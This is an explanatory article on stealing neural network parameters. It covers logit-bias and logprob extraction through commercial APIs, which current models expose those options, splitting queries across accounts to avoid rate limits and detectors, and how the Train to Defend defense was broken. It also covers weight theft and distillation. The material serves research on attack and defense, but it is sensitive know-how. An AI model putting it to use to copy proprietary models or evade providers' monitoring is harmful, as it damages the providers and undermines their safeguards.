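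Disguising the model's width takes fewer resources. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random noise, which made the model look 1,024 wide instead of 768. What the attacker extracts still contains the real layer. If the noise changes between queries, an attacker might also separate the false directions from the real ones by repeating a prompt, since only the noise would vary.

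### What APIs expose in late 2026

Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers have withdrawn logit bias and now return only the logprob of each generated token. However, OpenAI's 2026 API reference still lists logprobs and a logit bias from −100 to 100. OpenAI warns on its *Create chat completion* page that support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

Reasoning models have generally offered less. In 2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed both options as unsupported on reasoning models. However, users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained logprobs from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The posted examples had reasoning switched off. The same request failed on the original GPT-5 models. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that switches reasoning off, so it probably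 returns no logprobs, but OpenAI's general reference does not make this clear.

A user who tested gpt-5-chat-latest reported in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, that it accepted logit bias but not logprobs. An attacker could still try the token-only search with that combination. OpenAI later scheduled the model for shutdown in July 2026, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models, were still on its list in October with no shutdown date.

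*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini exposes scores for the 20 most likely tokens, as do several OpenAI models. Twenty scores per prompt are far too few for the last-layer attack unless the user can also change which tokens are scored. A provider therefore has to check every model it serves, including old ones, and test API options in combination.

### Rate limits

Limiting the number of queries preserves every API feature, but how well it protects a model depends on how many queries the attack needs. At 1,000 queries a second, the label-only attack on a six-layer network would take more than three years. Extracting babbage's last layer took fewer than 40 million queries, which would take about 11 hours at that rate, or about 46 days at ten queries a second. An attacker who split the queries among 100 accounts could finish any of these attacks 100 times faster,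 reducing the three years to 12 days.

A more targeted defense would limit how many times anyone can use logit bias on the same prompt. The attack needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model's width. If each query reveals up to five logits, the provider of a model with a width of 4,096 could allow about 800 such queries per prompt. However, a limit based on the true width would reveal that width, so the provider has to choose the number some other way. The provider also has to keep a record of past prompts.

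*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes requiring a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, instead of blocking queries. Extra accounts become less useful to an attacker because every query still requires computation, but an attacker with enough computing power can solve the puzzles.

### Detecting extraction

A provider can also look for suspicious patterns in queries, such as inputs that lie along a straight line, as in the attacks on small networks. An attacker using logit bias may send the same prompt thousands of times with a different bias each time, which few ordinary applications would do.

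*PRADA* (2018), an early detector for image classifiers, measures how far each new query is from earlier ones. It assumes that the distances between ordinary queries roughly follow a normal distribution, and raises an alarm when a customer's do not. The paper found that an attacker could avoid the alarm by adding dummy queries that make the distribution look normal. One attack on a traffic-sign classifier needed 41,160 dummies to hide 6,680 useful queries, so the attacker still had to send about seven times as many queries. PRADA does worse when the attacker sends natural images from another collection. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable for detecting attacks that copy a model's behavior in this way.

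A stricter detector also blocks more honest customers. If one customer in a thousand triggers a false alarm, a service with a million customers will have a thousand false alarms. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study a broad class of detectors that store past queries and compare new ones with them. They derive upper limits on how many attacks these detectors can catch for a given rate of false alarms.

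An attacker can spread queries over many accounts so that each account shows only a small part of the pattern. To detect the full pattern, the provider has to pool the queries of all its users, which creates a privacy risk. For example, if the provider allows 800 biased queries per prompt across all accounts, an attacker who is blocked after 500 learns that someone else has been sending exactly the same prompt.

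Even a provider that sees every query may be unable to recognize an attack. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies how someone can learn from another party's answers without revealing what they are learning. The learner's queries look random but contain a hidden structure that only the learner can use. Karchmer (2023) applied this idea to defenses that try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. He proved that, for some models, no efficient defense of this kind can both let ordinary clients use the model freely and stop every attacker.

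The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography, recovering a secret from equations with random errors, is as hard as researchers believe. It applies to models that can be represented by small decision trees, which reach each answer through a series of simple tests on the input. Neural networks can compute the same functions, so no detector of this kind can be guaranteed to work for all networks. But the proof does not show how to make the last-layer attack undetectable, and a detector may still catch the attacks published so far.

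## Testing a defense, and what any defense can guarantee

Rounding and label-only answers stopped the published attacks but were much weaker against attacks adapted to them. The same thing happened to the first training method designed to prevent parameter extraction. The researchers who broke that defense also worked out which step of the original attack had failed, and anyone testing a defense can do the same.

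### Train to Defend

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, left the outputs alone and changed how the network is trained. They added a penalty for differences between neurons in the same layer:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of squared differences between neurons' weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They reasoned that neurons with similar weights would switch together, so the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. The method adds no computation once the model is in use. Because the attacks recover one layer at a time, Kurian and Aysu argued that protecting the first layer is enough.

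The tests covered 13 small networks, seven of them trained on MNIST. A published attack extracted the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but had not extracted the protected ones after 48 hours. Protection changed accuracy on MNIST by less than one percentage point, and sometimes improved it, though the unprotected networks were only 70% to 91% accurate.

Kurian and Aysu also estimated the probability that a random input would put two neurons in different states. For the least similar pair in one network, the training penalty cut it from 0.74 to 0.0017. But an attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. They only need to cross one neuron's crease without crossing the other's, and can make the step as small as numerical precision allows.

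Suppose neuron A has z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and neuron B has z = 2.01x₁ − x₂ − 1. At the point (1, 1), A's z is 0, so A is about to switch, while B's z is 0.01. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces B's z by 0.0201, so both neurons switch. Lowering it by 0.00001 reduces B's z by only 0.00002, so A switches alone.

Wu and colleagues checked whether this happens in six of the protected networks that Kurian and Aysu had published. They made about 1.6 million probes at each of several step sizes. With steps of up to about 0.00003, no probe crossed the creases of two first-layer neurons. Even with steps of 0.001, only about 1% did. The attacker could therefore still measure the neurons separately.

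The original attack failed later, when it grouped its measurements by neuron. With 784 inputs, it assigned two measurements to the same neuron if as few as ten weights matched after rescaling, however much the others differed. One false match could also merge two whole groups. In the protected network with 64 neurons per layer, the attack made about 50,000 false matches and put all 64 neurons in one group. It made no false matches in the unprotected networks that Wu and colleagues checked.

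Their new rule, SimBreak, finds the single scale that best aligns two measurements across all the weights they share, then checks how much they still differ. For example, the first three entries of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 9) match after rescaling, but the best overall fit leaves a difference of about 6%. That is far more than measurement error, so the rule treats the two as different neurons. It also checks that the biases agree at the same scale, which distinguishes neurons that have parallel weights but switch at different points.

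With this one change, recovery of first-layer signatures rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks. The largest relative error was 2^−22.27, or about 2 × 10^−7. Making the neurons identical wouldn't help the defender either. Two neurons with the same weights and bias act as one neuron with a larger output weight, so the attacker can copy them as one.

Wu and colleagues did not recover the neurons' signs, the later layers or a working copy. The signs could be an obstacle, since Kurian and Aysu note that existing methods work poorly when no small input change affects one neuron without affecting similar ones. An attacker can try every combination of signs for about ten uncertain neurons, but not for 64. The experiment refutes the claim that similar weights hide the signatures, but it does not show that the whole defense fails.

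### How to test a defense

A defender has the real weights and can use them to find out why an attack failed:

1. Run the published attack on the protected model and on an unprotected one with the same architecture. If it fails on both, the test reveals nothing about the defense.
2. Compare each intermediate result with the real weights. Check that each critical point belongs to one neuron, that the measured weights are right, that each group contains only one neuron, and that the signs are correct. The first wrong result identifies the step that failed.
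3. Replace that step with one designed for the defense, then run the attack to the end. A later step may fail next and need the same treatment.
4. Record the number of queries and the error in the recovered weights, and repeat the test with stronger and weaker settings of the defense.

The second step would have exposed the problem with Train to Defend. Kurian and Aysu noticed that the attack formed too few groups, but concluded that some neurons shared a signature. Comparing the measurements with the real weights would have shown that the signatures were still distinct. Giving the attack up to 48 hours did not reveal this either, because it kept sorting new points by the same faulty rule.

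An adaptive test can show that a defense is weak, but it can't rule out a better attack. Kurian and Aysu acknowledged that their defense did not improve theoretical security, since the attack still needed only polynomial time. A stronger guarantee would require showing that every attack needs too many queries or too much computation.

### Neurons that almost never switch

The best evidence for such a limit comes from the hard-label setting. The 2024 label-only attack takes polynomial time only if the attacker can find bends in the decision boundary for every neuron. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) tested this assumption on 20-layer networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The researchers fed the networks random Gaussian inputs and recorded how often each neuron was active. In deeper layers, some neurons almost never switched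 between active and inactive, and the probability of the rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

The number of bends the attacker finds for a neuron is roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is active. This value is 0.5 for a neuron that is active half the time, but only about 2 × 10^−9 for one that is inactive once in a billion inputs. The attacker would therefore find about 250 million times as many bends for the first neuron as for the second.

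A neuron that is always inactive does not harm the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. A persistent neuron, which is always active, does contribute, so leaving it out makes the measurements of the next layer wrong. Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then leveled off.

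If a neuron is active on every possible input, no number of queries can reveal all its parameters. Its ReLU never changes z, so the neuron passes z directly to the next layer. Suppose two such neurons compute x₁ + 2x₂ + 5 and 3x₁ − x₂ + 7, and a neuron in the next layer adds twice the first to the second. The sum is 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 17, which many other pairs of neurons could also produce.

This protects the exact weights but not the model's behavior. Ito and colleagues' cross-layer extraction uses bends from neurons in the next layer. These neurons respond to the persistent neurons' inputs as well as to the outputs of the ordinary ones, so the attacker solves for both sets of weights together. The attacker can recover a single persistent neuron's weights up to scale, but not its sign or bias. If there are several persistent neurons, the attacker learns only which combinations they can produce.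 The copy can replace them with any set of neurons without a ReLU that produces the same combinations.

In one test on a layer of 256 neurons, the method correctly found that 13 were persistent and recovered their possible combinations with an angular error of about 10^−8. The copy is accurate as long as the neurons stay in their usual states. If 100 neurons each leave their usual state on at most one input in a billion, the copy is correct on all but at most one input in ten million. That figure applies only to the kind of input used to measure the probabilities, because a neuron that never changes state on random noise might do so on photographs.

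Ito and colleagues call both the 2024 attack and their own "entirely theoretical", because both depend on the attacker locating bends without numerical error. Their later end-to-end attack worked on trained networks, but only small ones. A defender can't gain much by making more neurons persistent. If every neuron were persistent, the network would reduce to one linear formula, which is easy to copy.

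### What cryptography can guarantee

Some networks are provably hard to copy, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from random ones, even after choosing many inputs. A neural network can compute such a function. An attacker who could learn to predict the network's answers from queries would have broken the function.

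Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka (2022) made this argument precise for ReLU networks in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. They showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every small network of a certain constant depth from queries. This is consistent with the polynomial-time attacks, because those attacks assume that the attacker can find and distinguish every neuron's critical points, and a network built to hide a secret might not allow that.

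However, the result probably offers little protection for useful models. It proves that some hard networks exist, but not that training produces them. Some outputs of a pseudorandom function reveal nothing about the others, while a useful classifier has to generalize from examples to new inputs. If a provider could train the model's behavior from data, an attacker with similar data and enough computing power could reproduce much of it. A provider could build a pseudorandom function into part of a model, but an attacker could still copy the useful behavior of the rest. Recovering the exact parameters might remain hard, but nobody has proved this for ordinary trained networks.

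No attack can extract more information from an answer than the answer contains. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 8 trillion bits in total. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each generated token carries at most about 17 bits. An attacker who starts with no information about the weights would therefore need at least 480 billion tokens to recover arbitrary values exactly.

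The true requirement could be far higher, since most generated text is predictable. It could also be lower if the attacker already knows something about the parameters, for example because the model is a modified version of a public one. Returning logprobs weakens the guarantee, since 20 precise numbers per token can carry dozens of times more information than the token. The guarantee covers only exact recovery, and an approximate copy may need much less information.

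### What still protects the largest models

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks did not scale to commercial language models. The models take tokens as input, use other activation functions, contain components such as attention, are far larger, and return outputs with limited precision. Later research has weakened some of these obstacles more than others.

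The choice of activation function now offers the least protection. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends the attacks to four more activation functions (Leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU and the step function) and reports experiments with both numerical outputs and labels. Other 2026 attacks recover networks or isolated blocks with the smooth activations common in language models.

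There has been less progress on complex components. Liu and colleagues extracted small convolutional networks with pooling, which reduces each small region to its largest or average value. When two values tie for the largest, the output has a crease that reveals the difference between two shifted copies of the same weights. The attacker can use this difference to work out the weights and the size of the region. For one network, the 1.5 million queries needed to extract the parameters were also enough to identify its design. However, the largest standard network they tested was a variant of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. None of these attacks recovers an attention layer, which lets a language model combine information from different tokens.

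Keeping the architecture secret, which was not one of the five obstacles, barely slowed the attack by Shen and colleagues. On one small network, their attack took 18.7 seconds, compared with 17.3 seconds for an attack that was given the architecture. They leave more complex architectures to future work.

Token inputs remain a serious obstacle because the attacks measure slopes by changing an input very slightly, and there is nothing between one token and the next. Ordinary image files, which some models also accept, don't allow steps that small either. The attacks on isolated transformer blocks avoid the problem only by bypassing the ordinary API.

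Low-precision arithmetic inside the model can also still hinder attacks, even those that work with rounded outputs or labels, because they assume that the model computes precisely. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* explains that in a common 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. If a value inside the model is 1 and the attacker tries to raise it by 0.00003, it stays at 1. Larger steps avoid this but are more likely to cross several creases.

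Size is probably the hardest obstacle. The 2020 attack needed about 30 queries per parameter for a network with one hidden layer. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters would take 2.1 trillion queries, or 67 years at 1,000 queries a second. At the 40,000 queries per parameter that the eight-layer MNIST network required, extraction would take about 89,000 years. Better attacks could lower these figures, and an attacker could use many accounts, but rounding errors would still build up from layer to layer. Researchers have weakened individual obstacles on separate small models, but extracting a whole frontier model would require overcoming all five at once.

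### Theft and distillation

Someone who steals the file containing the weights avoids all these obstacles. The copy is exact, and the thief needs no knowledge of how the model works. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including using stolen credentials, compromising suppliers and bribing employees. It also proposed five security levels, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

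Because model weights are large files, limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them gives a company more time to notice a theft. In May 2025, Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had set such a limit. A one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second, but 93 days at one megabit per second.

When a model runs on a customer's device, an attacker can also try to extract it by measuring the device's power use as it computes. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulated this attack on an eight-layer image classifier. Even 150,000 noise-free measurements did not reveal every weight exactly, but 5,000 were enough to build a copy that matched the original's accuracy. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

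Distillation also aims for a useful copy instead of exact weights, and it works through an ordinary API. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 1,000 generated tokens, the total would be 16 billion, or one thirtieth of the minimum needed to recover a trillion arbitrary 8-bit parameters. The exchanges could still be valuable for training another model. Rounding scores or removing logit bias would not have prevented this, because the companies wanted the text itself.
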